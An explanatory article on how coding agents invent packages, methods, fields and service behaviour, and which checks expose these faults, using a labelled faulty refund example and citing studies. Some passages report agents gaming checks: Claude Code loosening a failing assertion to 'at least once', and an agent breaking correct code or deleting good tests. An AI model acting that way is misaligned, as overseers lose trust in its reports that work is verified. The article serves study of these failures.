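# Checking agent-built software integrations against the real interfaces they call

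## Integrations, mocks and the question of what a test can know

An integration is code that lets one program use another. For example, a web shop that takes card payments almost always relies on a payments company to move the money. The shop's code sends the company a request, waits for the response and acts on it. The program that makes the calls is the consumer, and the service or library that answers them is the provider. They connect through an interface, which may be a library that the consumer's developers install and call directly, a web API, or a data format that one program writes and the other reads. A web API is a set of addresses ("endpoints") to which a program sends requests over the internet. Requests and responses carry named pieces of data, called fields, such as the amount of a refund.

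An integration works only if the consumer's code matches the interface in detail, from exact names to less visible behaviour, such as the error returned for an expired card or the effect of sending the same request twice. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, now do much of this work. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, lists failed calls to outside services among nine recurring faults in what these agents build. One source of such failures is the confabulated dependency, which is a package, method, endpoint, field or behaviour that the agent's code relies on but that does not exist in the form the code requires.

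An invented dependency can be hard to notice because the agent usually writes the tests too, and they may contain the same invention. To expose it, a check must compare the code against something the agent did not make, such as the public package catalogue, a machine-readable description of the API, or the running service. These checks differ considerably in how much effort they take and when they run, and each misses some of the agent's false assumptions.

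### How a coding agent builds an integration

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a widely used agent, divides the agent's work into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Building a new integration follows much the same cycle, but the agent also has to write the tests because none exist at the start.

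Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the software around the model in OpenAI's Codex executes each command the model requests, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a message to the user instead of another command. This stopping rule does not require any comparison of the work with the outside world. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a similar default for Claude Code, in which the agent stops when it judges the task complete and hands back "something it believes works". A user can set a firmer condition, and the guide recommends countable ones, such as the number of tests passed. But if the agent wrote those tests, the condition still checks its work only against other work of its own.

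The agent can still search the web, read the library's source and, with network access and credentials, call the service. But the cycle doesn't require it to, and when the test passes, the agent sees no error message that might have prompted it to look.

### Unit tests, mocks and oracles

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, often a single function, on a chosen input and checks the result. For payment code this is awkward. A test that called the real service would need a network connection and an account, might move real money, and would fail whenever the service was down. Developers therefore replace the provider with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared responses. Specialists distinguish several kinds of stand-in, but Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, follow common usage and apply "mock" to the whole family. (They also find that agents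 add mocks more often than other contributors do.)

Mocks do catch real errors. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that charges a card and may try up to three times if the bank's server times out. The mock of the bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A faulty version makes a third call after the approval. Its final result is still "paid", so it passes a check on the result alone, but it fails a second check that requires exactly two calls to the bank.

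That fault is in the consumer's own logic. If the developers had been wrong about the bank, for example because its real library has no `authorize` method, the test would have given the same results. Hora and Robbes point out that mocks guarantee success only if they match the real implementation, and Ning and colleagues find that mocks that run without error often don't match their references.

A test's oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a function D that takes a record of what a test did and observed, and returns true or false. The paper also defines an imaginary oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it passes is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every record a), and complete if it passes everything that is correct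 (G(a) ⇒ D(a) for every a). Nobody has G except in trivial cases, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a good substitute. A test that passes on a confabulated interface has an unsound oracle, because D returns true where G would return false.

How much to trust a substitute depends on where its verdict comes from. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies and asked of each oracle "what one would point to when defending a pass or a fail". Two assertions can be identical even though one encodes a written specification and the other only what a model learned in training. Just over half of the studies reach their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and they concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

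For integrations, it is useful to distinguish internal coherence from external ground truth. Internal coherence is agreement among things the agent made, such as its code, mocks and tests. External ground truth is evidence about the interface from the provider or another source the agent did not write. Unlike G, this evidence is available to developers and can be wrong. Mughal and Bilal accept an inspectable description of intended behaviour as a specification, even in a borderline case where the model produced it. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a model can describe an endpoint that does not exist, so its description is not external ground truth.

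Common measures of test quality do not distinguish tests with correct expectations from tests whose wrong expectations match faulty code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) observes that a test with wrong expectations passes on the faulty code and also covers it. A score based on pass rates and coverage therefore rewards that test.

### A refund that passes its test

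ExamplePay is an invented payments service, and the code below is invented too. A shop wants to refund part of an order: 25 dollars out of 80, because one item arrived broken. ExamplePay has a web API and a Python library for calling it. Each refund request carries an idempotency key, a label that the consumer chooses so that the service can recognise a repeat of the same request. A coding agent writes this function:

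```python
# refunds.py
def refund_part(client, charge_id, cents, key):
    refund = client.refunds.create_partial(   # fault (b)
        charge=charge_id,
        amount=cents,
        notify_customer=True,                 # fault (c)
        idempotency_key=key,                  # fault (d): "a repeat is always safe"
    )
    return refund["id"]
```

It also writes a weekly job, which calls `refund_part` again, with the original key, for every refund that the shop has no confirmation of. The agent's work contains four faults:

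- **(a) A package that does not exist.** The weekly job imports `examplepay_retry`, which nobody has published.
- **(b) A method that the real library lacks.** The library has `refunds.create` and no `refunds.create_partial`.
- **(c) A field that the service does not offer.** ExamplePay has no `notify_customer` field and rejects a refund request that contains one.
- **(d) A false belief about behaviour.** The agent supposes that a repeated request can never refund twice. ExamplePay deletes idempotency keys after 24 hours and treats any later request as new.

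Then the agent writes a test:

```python
from unittest.mock import MagicMock
from refunds import refund_part

def test_repeat_does_not_refund_twice():
    client = MagicMock()
    client.refunds.create_partial.return_value = {"id": "re_1"}

    first = refund_part(client, "ch_9", 2500, key="order-17")
    second = refund_part(client, "ch_9", 2500, key="order-17")

    assert first == second == "re_1"
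    client.refunds.create_partial.assert_called_with(
        charge="ch_9", amount=2500,
        notify_customer=True, idempotency_key="order-17")
```

The test passes with faults (b), (c) and (d) all present. According to the documentation of Python's standard mocking library, *unittest.mock*, `MagicMock` objects create attributes and methods when code accesses them, so `create_partial` exists on the mock only because the code refers to it. The mock accepts any arguments, so the invented field goes through, and the last assertion confirms only that the code sent what the agent meant it to send. The test misses the double refund because the mock returns the same prepared value on every call, which is the only reason the two identifiers match. The test contains no account balance or clock, so the result could not have been different.

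The mocking library's `patch` function, which swaps a mock into existing code, refuses by default to replace an attribute that does not exist. The documentation warns that with this check turned off, "you can write passing tests against APIs that don't actually exist". The check doesn't apply to the refund test, which builds a bare `MagicMock` and passes it directly to the function. Python also offers "autospec", which copies the names and call signatures of a real object onto the mock. If the real library is installed, an autospecced mock can reject `create_partial`, because its interface is copied from code the agent did not write.

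Fault (a) takes more effort to hide. If a package is missing, Python stops at the `import` line and the test never gets going. To pass, a test has to place a stand-in in `sys.modules`, the dictionary in which Python keeps the modules it has already loaded:

```python
with patch.dict("sys.modules", examplepay_retry=MagicMock()):
    import weekly_job      # now succeeds
```

Mocking an import is a reasonable technique, and the blog post *Python: Mock an inner import* (2024) suggests it for modules that are resource-intensive to import or not always present in the test environment. But when an agent sees an import fail, the package may be missing from this machine or may not exist anywhere, and the same line of code suppresses the error in both cases.

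Real providers place conditions on their idempotency guarantees much like the one behind fault (d). Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and that reusing a removed key produces a new request. When a client retries a failed request, version 1 returns the saved response, even if it was a server error, while version 2 attempts the failed work again. Cash App limits its guarantee to a single region, so a retry through another region creates a second payment.

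The invented refund is partial because an accidental repeat of it could go through. Under the rules in Stripe's *Create a refund*, a second full refund of the same charge raises an error, but partial refunds can continue until they use up the charge. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes an optional parameter for preventing such repeats, in which the caller states how much it has already refunded. A developer could know every method and field of these services and still mishandle a repeated refund request.

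### From the agent's belief to the deployed service

Several steps separate what the agent believes about an interface from what happens to the customer's money. The belief comes from training and from whatever the agent has read during the task. The next step is the provider's documentation, which people write for other people. There may then be a published schema, a machine-readable description of the requests, responses or messages that the interface allows. The provider's code follows, and the last step is the deployed service, which runs one version of that code with particular settings and data.

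An interface's documentation, schema and deployments can differ from one another. Documentation falls behind the code, schemas leave out rules about time and order, and two deployments of the same service can have different settings. In 2024, Checkout.com's *Idempotency* page listed a lifetime for idempotency keys of 24 hours in production and 120 seconds in the sandbox, the copy of the service that the provider runs for testing without real money. An accurate measurement in the sandbox would therefore have given a developer the wrong lifetime for production.

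Each kind of outside check ties the agent's work to one link of this chain:

| Link | Checks that consult it |
|---|---|
| Documentation and published standards | Conformance suites: shared tests of whether an implementation follows a standard |
| Published schema | Schema validation: a program compares each request and response with the schema |
| Provider's code | For a library, package registries (the catalogues from which developers install packages) and type checkers (which compare calls with the library's declared names and types); for a service, contract tests, which replay the consumer's expectations against the provider |
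| Deployed service | Live runs; at one remove, sandboxes, recordings of earlier traffic, and behavioural clones, which are working imitations that the service's users build |

A check further down the chain is better in some ways but may cover fewer cases. A live run shows what the service did once, with one set of data, whereas a schema covers every request of a given shape, including those nobody thought to send.

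Without an outside check, the four faults surface only in production, and at bad times. The missing package stops the weekly job as soon as someone tries to install or run it for real. The call to the missing method fails on the first real refund, while a customer is waiting. The invented field stays hidden until someone fixes that call, because no request reaches ExamplePay before then. If the service ignored unknown fields, it would then make the refund without notifying the customer or reporting an error. The double refund happens only if a response is lost, the request is retried after the key has gone, and the charge has enough money left for a second refund. It may be months before all three happen together, and both requests will then succeed.

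## Why tests written by the same agent pass

The bug behind the double refund can stay in the code for months before it causes one, because nothing in the agent's own work contradicts the belief that produced it. The agent wrote the code, the mock and the assertions from the same understanding of ExamplePay. Where that understanding is wrong, all three are wrong in the same way and still agree. This is a common-mode error, a single mistake that appears in two or more artifacts because they share a source.

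Engineers have proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that different teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independent mistakes would explain. A coding agent usually writes its tests with its own code still in its context, so there is less reason to expect independent mistakes from it than from programmers who worked separately.

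### How one false belief reaches the test

Take fault (d), the belief that a repeated refund request can never refund twice. It enters the agent's work in three steps:

1. The agent writes the weekly job to resend each unconfirmed refund with its original key, however old the key is.
2. To test this, it needs a prepared reply for the second request. If repeats are always safe, ExamplePay must return the original refund, so the mock returns `re_1` both times.
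3. The agent then needs an expected result. By the same reasoning the two identifiers should match, so the assertion requires that.

The test then passes. It would also pass if ExamplePay kept keys forever or deleted them after a minute, so passing is no evidence that the agent is right about how long ExamplePay keeps them.

Writing more tests of this kind doesn't help. The agent could test a refund of ten dollars, a refund on another charge and a request repeated five times, but it would base each mock reply on the same belief. Measuring coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run, doesn't help either. The existing test runs both statements in the body of `refund_part`, so the function already has 100% coverage, yet it contains three faults. An extra test helps only if the agent learns something new before writing it, for instance by reading ExamplePay's page on key lifetimes.

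### Why the mock accepts an invented method

Fault (b), the missing method, ought to be easier to catch, since Python normally stops with an error when code asks for something that does not exist. As in the refund test, a bare `MagicMock` removes that error:

```python
>>> client = MagicMock()
>>> client.refunds.create_partial
<MagicMock name='mock.refunds.create_partial' id='...'>
>>> client.refunds.give_the_money_back_nicely
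<MagicMock name='mock.refunds.give_the_money_back_nicely' id='...'>
>>> object().create_partial
AttributeError: 'object' object has no attribute 'create_partial'
```

When Python cannot find an attribute in the usual places, it looks for a special method called `__getattr__` on the object's class. Most classes don't define this method, so Python raises an `AttributeError`. The mock's class defines one that builds a new mock under the requested name, stores it and returns it.

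The mocking library does reject a few names by default, mainly ones that look like misspellings of its own checking methods, such as `assret_called_with`. Such a typo would otherwise silently disable a check. The library can catch these misspellings because it defines the methods, but it has no list of ExamplePay's methods unless a developer binds the mock to the installed package.

### What mutation testing measures

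Mutation testing is a stricter way to grade tests than coverage, which is perfect for any suite that runs every line, even if the suite asserts nothing. A tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each changed version, or mutant. If a test fails, the mutant is "killed". The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total, and it is very low for a suite that asserts nothing.

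The refund test does well by this measure. Here are five possible mutants of `refund_part`:

| Change to the function | Result of the refund test |
|---|---|
| `amount=cents` becomes `amount=0` | Fails |
| `return refund["id"]` becomes `return None` | Fails |
| `idempotency_key=key` disappears | Fails |
| `notify_customer=True` disappears | Fails |
| `create_partial` becomes `create` | Fails |

The score is five out of five, but the last two changes are repairs. Removing `notify_customer` corrects fault (c), and renaming the method corrects fault (b). The test still gets credit for rejecting both, because mutation testing treats any change to the original code as a fault. A developer who fixed the function by hand would see the same failures and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

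A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code. This is useful because insensitive tests catch few errors, but the score doesn't measure whether the original code was correct or whether the mock behaves like the service.

### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much it matters that an agent has already written the code when it writes the tests. They used three public benchmarks of programming tasks. Each task comes with a description, a correct solution and a set of tests. Five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions per task. For each task, the researchers took the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the one that failed the fewest.

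The researchers compared two ways of getting tests for this faulty code. In the first, they asked the model for unit tests in a conversation that already contained the task and the faulty solution, presented as the model's own answer. This imitates an ordinary session with a coding assistant. In the second, they gave the model only the task description in a fresh session. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct solution.

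Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap appeared with all five models and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The number of tests does not explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when asked to question and revise them with the code in view and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Coverage does not explain it either, because it was above 95% for every model in both workflows.

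Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded whether each test made the faulty code give a different output from the correct solution, regardless of what the test's assertion expected. Tests written from the description alone often did this least, yet they detected the most faults. The most likely explanation is that tests written with the code in view often triggered the faulty behaviour but asserted that it was correct, although the study did not grade the assertions directly.

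Other comparisons in the study fit that interpretation. In fresh sessions, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Then removing the description, so that the model saw only the code, made no statistically significant difference. The models seem to have relied on the code when they had it and made little use of the description. Asking them to reason step by step first did not restore the lost detection. On one benchmark, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the full description with the code.

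These results favour writing tests without seeing the code, but the better workflow still missed three out of four faults. That workflow is "tests first" only in a loose sense, because the model wrote the tests in a separate session. The results may not apply to an agent that writes tests and then code in a single conversation.

The tasks were standalone problems, so the percentages don't carry over directly to integrations. The researchers excluded code that crashed, and a call to an invented method crashes unless a mock hides it, so the rates are weak evidence about faults like (b). They are more relevant to fault (d), where the code runs but does the wrong thing. However, a benchmark's description contains all or most of the right answer, and a fresh session can recover it from there. A request to "refund part of an order" doesn't include how long ExamplePay keeps its keys. A fresh session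 of the same model would have to fill that gap from the same training, and could easily fill it with the same false belief. Separating the two jobs may therefore help less with integrations, though the study did not test this.

### How faithful agents' mocks are

When an agent uses a mock, it writes both the consumer's side of the exchange and the provider's. Hora and Robbes measured how often agents add mocks, using more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to a project's code) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had configuration files for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest.

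Part of that gap reflects which projects use agents most. Within the same projects, the difference was small where agents were very active (medians of 36% and 28%) and negligible where they were less active (27% and 24%). The researchers identified mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so their figures measure how common mocks are, not whether they are accurate.

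Developers can tell an agent when to use mocks, but few seem to. Of about 112,000 `CLAUDE.md` files on GitHub, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code, about 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks. Such instructions don't always work. The browser-use project tells agents to mock only the language model, but Hora and Robbes found two agent commits in the project that seemed to break this rule.

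MockBench, a benchmark that Ning and colleagues built from 165 test suites for real Java and Python projects, tests how well models write mocks. The researchers removed the mocks from each suite, along with their prepared replies and the assertions about how the code should call them, and asked the model to recreate them. For the agents, they also cut off the network and deleted the real dependencies' code, so an agent could only infer a dependency's behaviour from the code that used it. An agent is in much the same position when it integrates a service that it cannot reach and whose documentation it has not read.

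The study tested three agents (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), all running DeepSeek-v4-pro. It also tested the model alone, answering once without running anything. Comparing the agents with the model alone can show what repeatedly running tests and repairing failures adds.

Using an agent helps a great deal if the aim is a test that runs. When an agent delivered a suite within the five-minute limit, more than 99% of the test cases passed in Java and all of them passed in Python. In nearly all the remaining failures, the agent ran out of time.

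Agreement with the reference suites was much lower. Ning and colleagues scored it with F1, a number from 0 to 100 that combines two shares: how much of what the agent wrote matches the reference, and how much of the reference the agent reproduced. The agents averaged:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to mock | 84 | 82 |
| Prepared replies | 69 | 49 |
| Assertions about calls | 62 | 45 |

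The hardest part of the prepared replies was the value to return. An agent can find a method's name and arguments in the code that calls it, but that code doesn't contain the reply. In one task from Apollo, a configuration system, the reference mock returned true for one combination of application, client address and namespace, and false for everything else, while the agent's mock returned true for everything. The ExamplePay mock has the same defect because it returns `re_1` for every request.

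To find out what the passing suites could detect, the researchers used a form of mutation testing aimed at the calls between the code and its dependencies. They duplicated a call, dropped one, changed an argument, added a forbidden call or swapped the order of two. They kept only the faults that slipped past the ordinary assertions on results and that the reference's assertions about calls then caught. The reference therefore detects all of these faults by construction, and the question is what share of them the generated suites also detect:

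| | Java: test cases that pass | Java: faults detected by passing suites | Python: test cases that pass | Python: faults detected by passing suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44% | 69% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 89% | 64% | 96% | 70% |
| OpenCode | 83% | 60% | 83% | 82% |

In Java, the agents got far more tests running but were no better overall at detecting faults. This comparison is weak because DeepSeek alone scored 69% on fewer than half of the tasks, possibly the easier ones, and its score varied by about ten points between repeated runs. The Python comparison is more informative because Claude Code and OpenCode completed about as many suites as the model alone did. Their suites detected fewer faults. Repairing tests until they passed appears to have made them less likely to fail on faulty code.

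A task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests through a system, shows how this can happen. The reference test requires exactly two calls to a method that returns a database version. Claude Code first wrote an assertion that expected one call, and the test failed. Instead of correcting the number to two, it changed the assertion to "at least once", which passed but would also accept three or more calls.

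The researchers examined 660 suites by hand and found that the model alone made its most common mistakes in the prepared replies, while the agents made theirs in the assertions about calls, which they often left out. Raising the time limit from five minutes to ten let the agents finish more suites but did not improve their scores for replies or assertions.

MockBench is limited as evidence about integrations because it scores agents against tests written by developers, without using a live service. The Java tests were mostly the projects' own, with additions, and the benchmark's builders wrote the Python tests. An agent's mock could differ from the reference and still describe the real dependency correctly, and a mock that matched the reference would repeat any mistake its developers had made. The scores therefore measure how well agents reconstruct what careful developers expected, not how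 well their mocks match the real service.

### What self-written tests do catch

An agent's own tests are still useful. They catch slips, where the agent knew the right thing but wrote something else, such as returning the wrong variable. They also catch crashes in the consumer's own code, for example on an empty order, and regressions, where a later change breaks something that used to work. If someone later edits `refund_part` so that it sends dollars instead of cents, the refund test will fail. In all these cases, only the code is wrong, and the test still checks for the right result. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded crashes and the faults that were easiest to expose, so the low detection rates they found leave out much of this benefit.

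Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in favour of self-written tests in *TDD-Agent*. Their agent writes tests for a missing function, writes the function, then revises both for up to ten rounds based on the results. They tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects and graded it with each project's own tests, which the agent never saw. With GPT-5-mini, it completed 78% of the functions correctly, against 61% for mini-SWE-agent with the same model. The figures were 91% and 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 59% and 53% with a smaller Qwen model.

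The agent's tests improved along with its code. When Yu and colleagues ran the tests on the correct version of each function, more suites passed and their mutation scores rose over the rounds. The mutation scores mean more here because the researchers made the mutants from code they knew was correct and gave zero to any suite that rejected it, whereas an agent working on a new integration has no correct version to start from.

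Most of the remaining failures were what Yu and colleagues call "matched", meaning that the function passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. In less than 10% of the failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or deleted a good test that the code failed. More often, the agent had misunderstood what the function should do, and its tests either did not exercise the missing behaviour or expected the wrong one. Every revision responded to those same tests, so further rounds could not reveal the problem.

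Another reason for caution in applying these results to integrations is that the agent worked inside a complete project, with the surrounding code available to read and all the dependencies installed. When a self-written test calls real code, its result depends partly on code the agent did not write, and a call to an invented function will fail unless a mock hides it. Some of TDD-Agent's success may come from this. An installed library can provide the same check in an integration, but the code that determines how long ExamplePay keeps its keys runs on ExamplePay's servers.

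### How much a passing test should reassure

A small calculation shows what these detection rates mean for someone looking at a passing test suite. Suppose that one integration in ten is wrong before any testing. That figure is only illustrative. Suppose too that the tests never reject a correct integration. If *p* is the share of integrations that are wrong and *d* is the share of wrong ones that the tests detect, Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a pass:

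P(wrong | pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

It is easier to follow with 1,000 integrations, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are correct:

| Detection rate | Wrong ones that pass | All that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 86 | 986 | 8.7% |
| 25% | 75 | 975 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

Konstantinou and colleagues measured the first two rates on a different kind of task. At those rates, a pass should lower an estimated 10% chance of a fault only to 8 or 9%. A check would have to detect nine faults in ten to lower it to about 1%. Real test suites also reject some correct code, as the refund test would, which makes the remaining risk slightly higher than the table shows. For a fault like (d), where the mock is built on the same false belief, the detection rate is zero and the risk stays at 10%.

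Adding test suites reduces the risk that an integration is wrong only if the new suites can detect faults that the earlier ones miss. If ten suites each detected 25% of faults, and each missed faults independently of the others, a wrong integration would pass all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75^10), and the risk after ten passes would be 0.6%. But if all ten came from the same beliefs, they would miss the same faults, and the risk would stay at 7.7%, its level after one pass.

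## Checking that packages and methods exist

The first two faults in the refund code are easy to check against sources the agent did not write. Looking up `examplepay_retry` in the package registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript) can reveal fault (a), the invented package, and inspecting the installed library for `create_partial` can reveal fault (b), the invented method.

### Five checks in order

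The check that takes the least work is a registry lookup. A program sends PyPI a package name and gets back status code 200 if the package exists or 404 if it doesn't. PyPI returns 404 for `examplepay_retry`. The lookup doesn't run any of the package's code, but it can't detect fault (b) because PyPI's index doesn't list methods.

The next check is a clean installation from a lock file, which records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. The installer starts with an empty environment and adds only what the lock file lists. This exposes undeclared packages that happen to be on the developer's machine. It also stops fault (a), because no tool can lock a version of a package that nobody has published. The lookup should come first, since installing a package can run code from it. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a coding agent that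 tried to install a package it had invented. The installation failed, but if an attacker had published something under that name, it could have compromised the whole system.

An import check then loads each of the project's modules in the clean environment. It has to run outside the test suite so that no test can add a stand-in module to `sys.modules`. Python stops at the line that imports `examplepay_retry`, but it doesn't look up `create_partial` until a refund runs, so this check also misses fault (b).

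Type checkers such as mypy and Pyright can find fault (b) without running anything, much as a Java compiler does before a program can run at all. But neither tool, with its default settings, would object to `refund_part` as the agent wrote it, because the function doesn't state what `client` is. Mypy skips the body of a function that has no type annotations, and Pyright allows any method on an argument of unknown type. The function needs a more informative first line:

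```python
def refund_part(client: examplepay.Client, charge_id: str, cents: int, key: str) -> str:
```

If the library declares its types, both tools now report that `create_partial` does not exist.

The last check is inside the unit test, where an autospecced copy of ExamplePay's real client can replace the bare `MagicMock`:

```python
real = examplepay.Client(api_key="unused")
client = create_autospec(real)
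```

The test then fails when it tries to prepare a reply for `create_partial`, before it calls `refund_part`. Developers often build the mock from the class instead of an object. This can make the mock reject correct calls too, because many libraries attach parts such as `refunds` only when a program creates a client. In either case the agent still writes the replies, so the test still misses fault (d), the belief that a repeat is always safe.

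| Check | What it reads | Fault (a): invented package | Fault (b): invented method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | The registry's index of names | Stops it, unless someone has published the name | Misses it |
| Clean installation | The lock file and the registry's files | Stops it, with the same exception | Misses it |
| Import | The installed modules | Stops it, if no stand-in is present | Misses it |
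| Type checker or compiler | The library's declared names and types | Stops it | Stops it, if the type of `client` is known |
| Autospec | The real object, while the test runs | Not its purpose | Stops it |

The last two checks also catch fault (c), the `notify_customer` field, if the library declares every field. Some libraries instead accept any named argument and pass it on to the service, so the checks miss the fault.

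### How often models invent packages

In the first large measurement, Spracklen and colleagues used 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. In the commercial models' code, 5.2% of the packages referred to did not exist, compared with 21.7% in the open models' code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stood out, at 4.8%. The lowest rate was about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6% in 2024. All five models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

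The models in this study answered in a single reply and could not look anything up. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets a 404 error immediately. The rates therefore measure how often a model initially gives a false name, and fewer of those names should remain in an agent's finished code.

These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026. The earlier versions, which began to appear in May, gave 4.6% to 6.1%. They compared the models' answers with lists of package names saved in 2025, so packages published after that were counted as invented. They also looked for import names in a list of package names and so counted many correct import statements as errors. A Python package can have different names for installation and import. For example, a developer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`.

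For the new version, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly and matched import names to packages. The queries used two methods and ran in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented references fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that disappeared, 189 were import names and 51 were packages that already existed. Most of the rest were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

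A live lookup can also mistake an invented package for a real one. Churilov ran the models in April and queried the registries in November, and by then someone had registered 25 of the invented names. A plain lookup would have counted those as real packages, so the study compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A company that checks its agents' code against a saved list, or that looks up import names as if they were package names, will reject correct code.

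The rate also depends heavily on the request. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) gave six models 189 tasks that call for common Python libraries. None of the 1,134 resulting programs imported a package that did not exist. The only two names that had seemed to be missing, `cv2` and `dateutil`, are import names of real packages. The researchers then wrote 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, and 244 of the 600 resulting programs imported something that did not exist. Many of those prompts supplied the false name themselves, so the second result mostly measures how often models accept a false name they are given. The rate for an integration with a little-known service probably falls between the two.

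### How well type checkers find invented methods

There is less evidence on methods, and most of it concerns older models. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, collected Python code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three benchmarks that require libraries. They estimated that between 8% and 40% of answers used a nonexistent library feature. The upper figure is doubtful, because their breakdown for the three small open models gives only 5% to 22%. They identified these cases by the type of error the code raised, but when they inspected a sample by hand, more than a third of the sampled cases on two of the benchmarks came from unclear tasks.

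Static tools caught between 14% and 85% of the invented features, depending on the model and benchmark. The hand inspection of 600 cases gave less favourable results. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems, mypy or Pyright flagged 57% of the sampled cases but identified the actual fault in only 38%. On the other two benchmarks, they flagged about a fifth of the cases and identified the actual fault in 4% and 10%. Fixing the reported line would often have left the invented feature in place.

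The researchers also estimated that tools of this kind could catch at most 77%, 70.5% and 48.5% of the sampled cases in the three benchmarks. Some of the missed cases depend on data. In the data library pandas, for example, the same operation can return one type of object for a single column and another type for two. Others come from loose declarations, such as when a function that needs a simple list declares that it accepts almost anything. False alarms were also common. On BigCodeBench, the benchmark with the widest range of libraries, only about a third of the commercial models' programs that Pyright flagged contained an error.

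Results are better where the library's official description is complete and the language requires declared types. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds a table of every public class, method and constant from the specification that Google ships with Android, then looks up each name that generated code uses. The tool checked two open models' attempts to update 51 pieces of code from old Android methods to new ones. Every fault it reported was real, and it found 73% of one model's faulty updates and 90% of the other's. GPT-5-mini, judging the same code, found 67% and 56%, and between a third and a half of its reports were wrong.

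Most of the invented calls in that study used a method on the wrong kind of object, and some of those methods do exist in another class. Searching the whole library for the method name would have missed these errors. The tool avoids this by working out the object's type first and then looking for the method in that class. A Java compiler does the same for a complete project, so the tool is mainly useful for fragments that don't compile yet. The sample is small, but it suggests that the poor Python results come more from missing type information than from looking names up.

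### When the name exists but the package is wrong

A status code of 200 means that a package with the requested name exists, but it may not be the package the agent's code needs. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that researchers had given as examples of names invented by models, and all four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012, while the PDF tool is called `tabula-py`.

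An unrelated package like this one usually causes an error soon after installation. Slopsquatting is more serious. An attacker finds out which names models tend to invent and publishes malicious packages under them. When an agent later invents one of those names, it installs the attacker's code, and the registry lookup, the clean installation and the import all succeed. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Models also invent many of the same names. Churilov found 104 that all five models had produced, although the registries' rules block some of them.

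Attackers do not seem to have claimed many of these names so far. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, about 1% had an owner six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the other new owners may be researchers keeping the names from attackers. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a larger campaign, in which attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind that models invent. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

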